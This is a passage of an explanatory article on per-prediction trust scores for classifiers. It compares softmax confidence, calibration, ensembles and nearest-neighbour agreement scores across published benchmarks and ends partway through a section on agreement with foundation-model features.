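# Per-prediction trust scores for classifiers based on agreement between models

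## What a trust score for a single prediction is

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a news story, and gives it one label from a fixed list. A user who knows that 95 labels in 100 are right still can't tell which five are wrong. A per-prediction trust score is a number that indicates how far to rely on one prediction, computed without the true label of that input. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) lists several uses. A hospital could show the score to the doctor who has to act on a diagnosis, or send low-scoring cases to a human operator. An engineer could watch the scores over time for signs that the incoming data no longer resemble the data the classifier learned from.

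### Softmax confidence, and errors at 99%

Most neural-network classifiers already supply a candidate for such a score. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the label, and that largest value is the softmax confidence.

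If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are .67, .24 and .09, so it picks the first class with confidence .67. Multiplying every logit by five keeps the classes in the same order, so the label doesn't change, but the confidence rises to .993. The softmax formula doesn't tie the size of the logits to how often the network is right. Whether .993 is meaningful as a probability depends on how training affected that size.

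Training tends to push a network's confidence up. A network usually learns by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observe in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that already labels almost all its training examples correctly can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. Going from .90 to .99 on an example it already has right cuts that example's loss from .105 to .010. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse. They found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in deeper and wider networks, but do not claim that size is the cause.

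The softmax also divides all the probability among the listed classes, even for an input that belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute much of this to the exponential function, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the output. On ordinary test images, wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 86% for the digits, 80% for photographs in ten classes and 66% for photographs in a hundred classes.

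Worse cases are easy to find by searching for them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images and kept the mutants that raised a network's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that look nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. A network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object was harder to fool with raw pixel noise. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Because the images were made to fool the networks, they show that such errors exist but not how often they occur in normal use.

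Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for ReLU networks, a very common family, the problem comes from the architecture. A ReLU unit passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, $Vx + a$. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region. The logits there are $\alpha Vx + a$, so the gaps between them grow in proportion to $\alpha$, as in the multiplication by five above but without limit. Unless two rows of $V$ are identical, for almost every $x$ one class's logit outgrows all the others and the confidence tends to 1. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images,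 because it needs inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values can't. But it shows that very high confidence can reflect distance from the training data.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that turn out right at that confidence. In the illustration that Guo and colleagues give, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at .8 should get 80 of them right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

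$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

To measure the departure from this, they group predictions into 15 bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. On the hundred-class photographs, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points for a modern network with 110 layers and 4.9 for an older one with five.

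Ranking concerns only the order of the scores: whether right predictions sit above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A set of scores can rank perfectly and be badly calibrated:

- Right predictions: .99, .98, .97
- Wrong predictions: .96, .95

Every right prediction scores higher than every wrong one, so a cutoff between .96 and .97 separates them. But the scores are overconfident, because they average .97 and only three of the five predictions are right. If all five predictions scored .60 instead, the calibration would be perfect, but the scores would not help in choosing which prediction to check.

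Real classifiers often look like the first case. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of .97 for the digit classifier, even though it gave its errors a mean confidence of 86%. Language models that state a confidence with each answer can show the same pattern more weakly. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports a mean stated confidence of .790, an accuracy of .518 and an AUROC of .721 over 23,391 candidate answers. Read as probabilities, those confidences are 27 percentage points too high on average, but sorting answers by them is still comfortably better than chance.

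Poor calibration is easy to fix by using labelled examples held out from training to fit a function that maps the old confidence to a better one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* why this doesn't fix poor ranking. Suppose a system accepts the highest-scoring predictions and sends the rest to review. Its coverage is the share it accepts. If the new scores keep the order of the old ones, the system accepts the same predictions at any given coverage, so the accepted predictions contain the same errors.

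The most common remedy, temperature scaling, is a slight exception. It divides all the logits by one constant $T$, which never changes a label but can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With three classes, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of .79 and logits of (3, 2, −10) give .73. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ changes these confidences to .58 and .62, so the second input now ranks higher. Such swaps seem to matter little in practice. On the hundred-class photographs, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the shortfall from a perfect ordering, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most.

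The property a user needs depends on the job. A doctor who reads "90%" next to a diagnosis needs calibration, while a review team that has time to check only the lowest-scoring tenth of cases just needs a good ranking.

### Trust scores and audit scores

The literature uses "trust" for two quantities that become available at different times. A per-prediction trust score is available when the classifier makes the prediction. An evaluator computes an audit score after learning the true label, to measure how well placed the classifier's confidence was. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) proposes question-answer trust, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. This is an audit score, because the paper defines it "with full knowledge of the oracle answer", meaning the true label. A hospital could use it to grade a network on old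 scans with known diagnoses, but not to decide whether a new scan needs a second look, because computing the score requires the diagnosis.

Overconfidence and overcaution belong on the audit side as well. Overconfidence is high confidence in a prediction that is wrong, and overcaution is low confidence in a prediction that is right. A confidence of .99 on its own is neither; it takes the true label to tell. (Guo and colleagues also call a whole network overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Such a network may still be right in most of its .99 predictions.)

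A network can be both overcautious when right and overconfident when wrong on the same kind of image. In *Where Does Trust Break Down?*, Hryniowski, Wang and Wong (2020) audited a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on 2,500 photographs and singled out those whose true label was "monitor". The network showed both faults on these photographs, and the audit scores of its right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. An audit can uncover a weak spot like this one, but it doesn't show which new photographs of monitors the network will get wrong.

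Checking a prediction requires the true label or some other reference point, and a running system rarely has the true label, as Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*. They use a short list of visible features instead. When a detector reports a person in an image, they check whether other detectors find a face, a palm or legs in the same place.

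### Where agreement comes from

Agreement is a more general substitute, because nobody has to write down what a person or a monitor looks like. Jiang and colleagues remark that a classifier's own scores may not be the best measure of its trustworthiness, and that even calibrated scores may rank predictions unreliably. So they compare the predicted label with labelled examples near the input. Their neighbour trust score is the distance from the input to the nearest other class divided by its distance to the predicted class. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) builds on this score.

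A trust score can also measure agreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task whose outputs are compared or combined. The vote share is the fraction of these models, called members, that give the predicted label. For text, a second language model can replace the other members. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run a second model once over the first model's answer and measure how improbable that answer is under the second model. They aim to catch confident errors, which no signal from the first model alone can expose if that model is as certain when wrong as when right.

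One view is that the classifier's own softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation, is a good enough trust score. The other is that a score should use evidence from labelled neighbours, the other members of an ensemble or a second language model. The two views differ on whether a score should penalise caution as well as overconfidence, whether models make the same mistakes (in which case their agreement means little), and whether ranking predictions by score finds the unreliable ones in practice.

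### Ten predictions

In this invented example, a lead classifier makes ten predictions, A to J. Four other models label the same ten inputs. The third column shows how many of the five models, including the lead classifier, give the lead classifier's label.

| Prediction | Softmax confidence | Models giving this label (of 5) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .99 | 5 | right |
| B | .97 | 5 | right |
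| C | .96 | 2 | wrong |
| D | .93 | 4 | right |
| E | .90 | 5 | wrong |
| F | .85 | 5 | right |
| G | .78 | 1 | right |
| H | .70 | 4 | right |
| I | .62 | 2 | wrong |
| J | .55 | 3 | right |

A trust score may use the confidence and the count. Only an audit score may use the last column, which is not known until later.

C is a confident error that most of the other models do not share. The lead classifier puts .96 on a wrong label, and three of the other four models give a different label. E is a shared error, meaning an input on which several models give the same wrong label. Here all five do, and the lead classifier's confidence is also high, so neither column indicates an error. On G, the lead classifier is right and the other four models are all wrong, but the count does not show whether those four gave the same wrong label.

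## The case for the classifier's own confidence

An agreement score takes more computation than softmax confidence, which the classifier already produces with every prediction. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the score finds errors that the classifier's own confidence misses. Researchers have found this harder than you would expect from the errors made with 99% confidence in the last section.

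### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the baseline that later scores have to beat. Their method requires no additional training. They ran a trained classifier on a test set, split its predictions into correct and incorrect, and measured how well softmax confidence alone separated the two groups. They did this for images and several kinds of text.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
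| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | .97 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 5.0% | .93 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 20.7% | .87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | .82 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | .89 |
| News stories, 40 subjects | 7.6% | .91 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | .96 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | .89 |

The classifiers ranged from a linear model over averaged word vectors, for the film reviews, to a 40-layer image network, so the result doesn't depend on one design. On the three image tasks, the AUROC falls as the error rate rises. The lowest AUROC in the table, .82, is still well above chance.

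AUROC can make a score look better than it is when errors are rare, and only 1.7% of the digit predictions were wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also measured precision, the share of flagged predictions that really are wrong, and averaged it over different cutoffs. For the digits it was 48%, against 1.7% for random flagging, so on average about half of the flags were false alarms despite the AUROC of .97. For the film reviews it was 36%, against 12% for random flagging.

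### Temperature scaling

Critics of softmax confidence usually say that it is too high. Temperature scaling corrects much of this by dividing the logits by a constant $T$ (the temperature) above 1, which pulls the probabilities closer together. Guo and colleagues leave the network's weights alone and choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held out from training. The search takes a fraction of a second. For their 110-layer network on the hundred-class photograph dataset, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

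More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single constant with a full matrix of weights, has more than 10,000 parameters for a hundred classes. It overfitted the held-out examples and widened the gap to 25.5 points. Even with temperature scaling, the chosen $T$ suits new data only if they resemble the held-out examples.

What it does to the ranking depends on the number of classes. Write $d_k$ for the lead of the winning logit over the logit of class $k$. With every logit divided by $T$, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winner's term gives

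$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \text{winner}} \exp(-d_k/T)}$$

With two classes, the sum has one term. The input with the larger lead has the higher confidence whatever $T$ is, so the ranking can't change.

With three or more classes, the top class has a lead over each of the others, and $T$ affects how much each lead counts. Inputs rank by their lead over the runner-up at a low temperature, because the runner-up dominates the sum, and by their average lead at a high temperature, because every class contributes. In the earlier example, logits of (2, 0, 0) have leads of 2 and 2, while logits of (3, 2, −10) have leads of 1 and 13. The first input has the larger lead over its runner-up and the second has the larger average lead, so they swapped places when $T$ rose from 1 to 2. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) repeats the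 common claim that temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, but this is strictly true only for two classes.

The swaps seem to help slightly. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But Rabanser and Papernot found almost no effect on the hundred-class photographs.

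Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every prediction within a range of confidences the same corrected value, so predictions at .91 and .99 may end up tied. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowered AUROC.

### Testing the rivals together

By 2022 researchers had proposed many replacements for softmax confidence, but they had mostly compared each one with others from its own subfield. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared them on one benchmark. They used six image collections and two kinds of classifier: a fairly small convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design, here pretrained on ImageNet). They tested on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of a known class (such as a breed of ape missing from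 the training data), and images from new classes.

They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all levels of coverage. The table gives this average for the convolutional network on ordinary test images, in errors per 1,000 accepted predictions, so lower is better.

| Score | Wild animals | ImageNet groups | Tumour tissue | Photos, 100 classes | Photos, 10 classes | House numbers |
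|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |

ConfidNet adds a component to the network and trains it to estimate the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain. Both beat plain softmax confidence on the tumour tissue and the ten-class photographs but did much worse on the wild animals. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, although scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs often did better on images from new classes.

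The result supports a single pass through a single network less strongly than it first appears, because one of the two scores that Jaeger and colleagues counted as softmax baselines averages many passes. Dropout switches off random units in the network, so leaving it on at test time and running the same image through 50 times produces 50 slightly different outputs. Their mean beat plain softmax confidence on all six collections in the table, though some of that gain came from better accuracy, which this measure also rewards. The benchmark did not include ensembles of separately trained networks or the neighbour trust score, so it can't show whether those are better.

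Jaeger and colleagues also found that some earlier comparisons had probably understated the performance of softmax confidence, the baseline. At the standard 32-bit precision, very high softmax confidences round to exactly 1, so many predictions tie and their order is lost. For the vision transformer on the ten-class photographs, switching from 32 to 64 bits raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from .86 to .95. Temperature scaling before the softmax also reduces the rounding, which may account for some of its benefit to ranking. When a new score beats softmax confidence by a few points on a highly accurate network, the difference may be due to rounding.

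### One larger model against an ensemble

Ensembles have a better record than most other alternatives, but someone who has the resources to train several networks could instead train one bigger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether the bigger network gives the same benefits.

They compared an ensemble of four copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The four copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, and the ensemble averaged their probabilities. They measured performance with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network both scored about .084 on the ten-class photographs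 and about .210 on a fresh set that other researchers had collected in the same way.

Equal averages could hide gains on different images, so Abe and colleagues also looked image by image. If $f_i$ is the output of member $i$, $\bar f$ the average output and $B$ the Brier score, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} B(f_i) - B(\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert f_i - \bar f \rVert^2$$

The left side is what averaging gains over a typical member, and the right side is the variance among the members, one of several measures of their disagreement. So averaging helps most where the members disagree most. Abe and colleagues found that the wider network helped on largely the same images as averaging did. They measured a correlation between the two sets of gains of .81 on the ordinary test set and .76 on the fresh one, about what they would expect from comparing two ensembles of equal quality.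 On this evidence, the members mostly disagree on images that a bigger network would handle better anyway.

They then used collections of 137 and 78 existing image classifiers to see how performance on ordinary test images predicts performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. An ensemble did better on shifted images than its members, but no better than a single network that matched it on ordinary images.

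This evidence is limited because Abe and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, calibration and the quality of the probabilities, and models with equal Brier scores can differ in how well they rank errors. They also matched the single network and the ensemble on performance, not on compute, and they concede that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

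Softmax confidence is still hard to beat with other scores computed from the same logits. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that softmax confidence had an AUROC of .83 to .85 on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. The closest other score, DOCTOR, differed by less than .001 on each type of corruption, and the largest raw logit did slightly worse than both.

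Ensembles are the main exception, as Rabanser and Papernot's results above suggested. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of many uncertainty methods, found no single best method, but ensembles were consistently among the best across its tasks. This counts against the claim that a classifier's own confidence is enough.

A specially designed single network can come close to an ensemble, though. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compared a five-member ensemble with one network that produces several internal opinions in a single pass. On a precision-recall measure of telling right predictions from wrong ones, the ensemble scored 99.32 out of 100 and the single network 99.18. The single network isn't a plain softmax classifier, so the result is better evidence for doing without extra models than for relying on softmax confidence.

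Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested a low-compute substitute for a second model when a language model is used as a classifier. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, answer multiple-choice questions, then ran a copy with its weights rounded more coarsely to see whether disagreement between the two revealed wrong answers. On 4,199 test questions, the best disagreement score had an AUROC of .684. The entropy of the model's own answer, which measures how widely its probability is spread over the options, had an AUROC of .682. The margin of error on the difference was about .01, so the disagreement score by itself was not measurably better than entropy.

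Asking the original model again with the options in a different order did raise the AUROC, to .732. So a single reading of a model's confidence can miss information that is available without an independent second model. Two rounded versions of the same weights are also about as dependent as two models can be, so their result is weak evidence about a second model with different training.

### What an ensemble costs

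*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that an ensemble of $M$ separately trained networks takes about $M$ times as much computation to train and run as one network. The members can train and run in parallel, so a user with enough hardware may not wait any longer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. Comparing several snapshots saved from one training run avoids the extra training, but every snapshot still has to process every input.

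Comparing several models is most expensive when the models are large. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that practitioners now usually adapt a large pretrained model to their task, and that training or running several of these can be prohibitively expensive. The comparison may also be less useful than it used to be, because copies adapted from the same pretrained model tend to end up similar and so rarely disagree.

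Another reason to use the computation for a better classifier is that it might get the answer right in the first place. A trust score only flags an error, which someone still has to review. Khan and T tested a similar trade-off by sending the questions with the lowest trust to a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. They measured computation by how much weight data the computer had to read. When they ignored the computation needed for the score itself, the score based on reordered options worked best for choosing which questions to send. When they counted it, the entropy score did better, because it needed no extra computation and so left more for sending questions to the larger model.

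This argument is weaker for someone who already uses the largest available model, or who already has several suitable models and only needs to run them.

### Confident errors

No score computed from a classifier's own output can separate a right prediction from a wrong one with the same probabilities. This is the main objection to relying on that output, and it is the reason for Gorbett and Jana's method. In the ten-prediction example, prediction B is right with a confidence of .97 and prediction C is wrong with a confidence of .96. Softmax confidence barely distinguishes them, but all five models agree on B and only two agree on C. Calibration doesn't help, because even when a confidence of .96 is perfectly calibrated, four in every hundred such predictions are wrong, and those four have the same confidence as the rest.

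Defenders of the baseline can reply that such errors may be too rare to matter much on average. If a calibrated classifier makes 900 predictions at .99 and 100 at .60, it should make about 9 errors in the confident group and 40 in the doubtful one. A team with time for 100 checks would find about 40 of the 49 errors by checking the doubtful group. To do better with the same number of checks, an agreement score would have to catch some of the 9 confident errors without losing as many of the 40. It might well lose some, because other models can be wrong where the classifier is right, as they were on prediction G.

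Confident errors are more common on some inputs than on others. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* also includes ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that other researchers chose because an image network had misclassified them. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only .55 on this set, and the best of the other scores computed from the logits reached .57. These photographs are an extreme case, but Rabanser and Papernot saw a milder decline as they moved test images further from the training data. An average also doesn't show which errors get through. A review team that starts with the least confident predictions will reach the confident errors last or not at all.

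## Agreement with labelled neighbours

A network can label a photograph "cat" with a confidence of .99 even when the photograph lies closer to the dogs in its training data than to the cats. Softmax confidence does not reflect this, because it is calculated using the network's weights and not the training examples. Those examples are usually still available with their labels, so a user can check whether the ones most like the new input carry the predicted label, and trust the prediction if they do. This approach assumes that inputs close together tend to belong to the same class, which *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls neighbourhood homophily.

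### From distances to a score

Jiang and colleagues start by cleaning the labelled data, one class at a time. For each example, they find the smallest ball centred on it that contains $k = 10$ examples of its class, counting the example itself. A large radius means the example lies in a sparse part of its class. They then drop the fraction $\alpha$ of the class with the largest radii. With $\alpha = 1/8$ and 1,000 examples labelled "cat", they drop the 125 most isolated. They choose $\alpha$ for each dataset by trying several values on the training data.

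Dropping isolated examples gives some protection against wrong labels. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", it lies among the dogs and far from most cats, so its radius is large and it is probably dropped. If it stayed, correct "dog" predictions close to it would look doubtful. Such mistakes are not rare. When Xiong and colleagues relabelled by hand 500 questions from a public dataset of 1.3 million, they estimated that 3% of the original labels were wrong.

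The second step compares two distances, each measured to the closest remaining example of a class:

$$\text{neighbour trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

Suppose the classifier predicts "cat". If the closest cat is 2 units away and the closest example of any other class is 6 away, the score is 6/2 = 3. If the closest cat is 4 away and the closest example of any other class is a dog 1 away, the score is 1/4 = 0.25. A score of 1 means both are equally close. If the score is below 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, would have chosen a different label. The score therefore measures how much the classifier agrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the cleaned data.

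The score has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so a team that wants to send doubtful predictions for review has to find a cutoff using labelled examples. For an input very far from all the training data, the two distances are nearly equal, because they can't differ by more than the distance between the two neighbours. The score is then close to 1, which favours neither class, whereas the softmax confidence of a ReLU network approaches 100%.

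### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the score that concerns agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier rather than with the true label. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label. No classifier can be more accurate, but building it requires knowing the true probabilities.

According to the theorem, with enough training data, a score far enough below 1 means that the classifier's label almost certainly differs from the Bayes-optimal one, and a score far enough above 1 means that it almost certainly matches. How far depends on a margin $\gamma$, which describes how reliably distance indicates the more probable class. If $\gamma = .2$ and the training set is so large that estimation error is negligible, a score below .8 implies a mismatch and a score above 1.25 implies a match. The theorem gives no guarantee for scores in between.

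A prediction that matches the Bayes-optimal classifier's can still be wrong. If 60% of patients with a certain set of test results have disease A and 40% have disease B, the Bayes-optimal classifier labels them all A and is wrong about 40% of them. Another classifier that does the same could get high trust scores for all these patients and make the same errors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim that the score can detect an unreasonable decision, not that it can predict every misclassification.

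The theorem also assumes that an input clearly closer to the dense part of one class is more likely to belong to that class, which is most of what a sceptic would want proved. It proves that a finite sample is enough to locate the dense parts, though the sample may have to be enormous. For data that fill a space of $D$ dimensions, the bound on the error in locating them shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/(2D)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving the bound therefore takes at least $2^{2D}$ times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in twenty. If the data lie near a surface of only $d$ dimensions within the larger space, $d$ replaces $D$ and the bound can shrink faster. Jiang and colleagues argue that real data often have far fewer degrees of freedom than raw measurements.

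### Good results on tables, poor ones on images

Their experiments fit this picture fairly well. They first trained three kinds of classifier on each of five datasets from the UCI collection, a public archive of machine-learning data: a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and logistic regression (a linear model). They sorted the test predictions by score, then checked how many of the highest-scoring ones were right and how many of the lowest-scoring ones were wrong. The neighbour trust score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying both right and wrong predictions.

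It also beat a simpler ratio that compares the two nearest classes without regard to the predicted label. That ratio shows only whether the neighbourhood is ambiguous, so an input surrounded by dog examples gets a high value even if the classifier labelled it a cat.

Jiang and colleagues compared the trust score with softmax confidence at successive stages of training a neural network on a small dataset of handwritten digits. The trust score did better at each stage, but its advantage shrank as the network improved. A plausible reason is that a better classifier has already learned most of what could be learned from the neighbours.

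Jiang and colleagues then tried convolutional networks on four larger image collections. The networks were 99.1% accurate on handwritten digits, 95.5% on house numbers, and 93.6% and 70.5% on photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a hundred classes (CIFAR-100), respectively. They concluded that the score may offer little or no improvement on such high-dimensional data, and called CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result".

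The shrinking advantage can't explain the CIFAR-100 result, because that network was the least accurate of the four and had the most room for help. The number of classes may be part of the reason. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and the "nearest other class" is the nearest of 99, so one of them may lie close to the input by chance even when the prediction is right.

### Learning how much the neighbours matter

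The neighbour trust score applies the same formula to every dataset and does not use the classifier's confidence. NeighborAgg, a method by Xiong and colleagues, replaces the formula with a small neural network. For each class, the method finds the $K$ training examples nearest to the input and converts each distance $d$ into a similarity, $e^{-d}$. The network takes these similarities and the classifier's softmax probabilities, and outputs a probability for every class. Xiong and colleagues train it on held-out labelled examples. The trust score is the network's probability for the classifier's label.

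They compared the result with softmax confidence and the neighbour trust score on three tasks with tabular data: identifying printed letters from numerical features, identifying types of land from satellite readings, and predicting which credit-card holders would default. The table gives the AUROC.

| Classifier | Task | Softmax confidence | Neighbour trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
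| Logistic regression | Letters | .85 | .96 | .99 |
| Logistic regression | Land | .88 | .92 | .93 |
| Logistic regression | Default | .65 | .62 | .68 |
| Random forest | Letters | .94 | .91 | .96 |
| Random forest | Land | .90 | .89 | .91 |
| Random forest | Default | .69 | .60 | .69 |
| Neural network | Letters | .91 | .89 | .95 |
| Neural network | Land | .84 | .88 | .92 |
| Neural network | Default | .69 | .60 | .70 |

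The neighbour trust score beats softmax confidence in only three of the nine cases, a much weaker result than Jiang and colleagues reported for tabular data. On the letters, it does far better than softmax confidence for logistic regression but worse for the random forest and the neural network. Logistic regression can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so the neighbours contain a lot of information that it can't use, while the other two classifiers can use more of it.

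The neighbour trust score does worse in every comparison on the task of predicting who will default. Two people with nearly identical records can differ in whether they default, so one neighbour's outcome is weak evidence of another person's. Similarly, in the case of the two diseases, many predictions are wrong even when they agree with the best possible classifier.

NeighborAgg does at least as well as the other two throughout the table. Xiong and colleagues also tested versions that used only the neighbours or only the softmax probabilities, and the combination did better than either on all seven tabular datasets in that test. On images, NeighborAgg improved less on the plain neighbour trust score. The two tied at .96 on handwritten digits, and NeighborAgg led by half a point on the ten-class photographs.

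NeighborAgg only partly measures agreement, since it can rely on the classifier's confidence when the neighbours are uninformative. For most of the classes in the land data where it gave the neighbours less weight, it gave the softmax probabilities more. It also gives a probability to every class, so it is itself a classifier. Where it uses much more information than the original classifier, as it probably does for logistic regression on the letters data, a user might do better to adopt its labels than to use it to flag doubtful predictions.

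### Near in which space?

All of these scores depend on how the user measures distance. For example, an input might have two measurements, both in centimetres. The closest example of the predicted class differs from it only in the first measurement, by 3 cm, and the closest example of another class differs only in the second, by 1 cm. The trust score is 1/3. If the second measurement is recorded in millimetres instead, the other class is 10 units away and the score rises to 10/3, so changing the units alone makes a suspicious prediction look trustworthy. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for a software version of the score, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales.

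Pixel distance is a poor guide to the content of an image, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change nearly every pixel value without changing what it shows. Users can instead measure distance between features, the numbers that an inner layer of a network computes from the image. Photographs of the same kind of object tend to have similar features even when their pixels differ.

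A ratio of distances can lose its meaning as the number of features grows. *TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) notes that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically within about .04 of zero, so unit vectors in those directions are about 1.41 apart, give or take 2%. If features were random, every input would be almost equally far from every class, and every neighbour trust score would be close to 1. Real features have more structure than that, so the calculation only illustrates the problem.

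Seldon suggests reducing the number of dimensions before computing the score. Jiang and colleagues tried this on images by compressing a layer of 512 features to 20, and they also tried the logits. They report little difference between these choices, although elsewhere in the paper they write that later layers generally work better. The score still performed poorly on CIFAR-100 after the dimensions were reduced.

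A subtler problem is that the classifier's own features aren't independent of its mistakes. If those features place a fluffy dog among the cats, the dog's nearest labelled neighbours are cats, and the wrong label gets a high neighbour trust score. Pixel distance avoids this dependence but is a poor measure of similarity in content. Features from a different network might avoid both problems.

### Comparing neighbours across two models

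Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, take the second set of features from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model already trained on a broad collection of data. Their main choice is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They compare neighbourhoods in the two sets of features because they can't compare the features number by number. The models may use different numbers of features, and even equivalent sets may differ by a rotation.

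For a new image, they rank the classifier's training images by similarity in the classifier's feature space, and rank the same images again in the foundation model's. They then check how high the classifier's $k$ nearest images come in the foundation model's ranking. If $r_i$ is the place of the $i$-th of these images there,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/\log(1 + r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/\log(1 + j)}$$

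The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take, so perfect agreement is 1. With $k = 2$, if the classifier's two nearest images come first and third in the foundation model's ranking, the agreement is .92. If they come seventh and fifteenth, it is .36.

Deng and colleagues use the agreement to adjust the softmax confidence. They divide each image's logits by its own temperature, $t + t_s \times \text{agreement}$, and fit the constants $t$ and $t_s$ on held-out labelled examples. If $t_s$ is negative, more agreement lowers the temperature and raises the confidence.

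The next table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-50 classifier. The last column uses CLIP as the only foundation model.

| Images | Softmax confidence | Neighbour trust score | Temperature scaling alone | Temperature from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | .942 | .958 | .938 | .975 |
| CIFAR-100 | .884 | .891 | .872 | .896 |
| STL | .957 | .977 | .955 | .993 |
| Birds | .860 | .845 | .859 | .883 |
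| Food | .888 | .857 | .886 | .923 |
| ImageNet | .862 | .754 | .864 | .864 |

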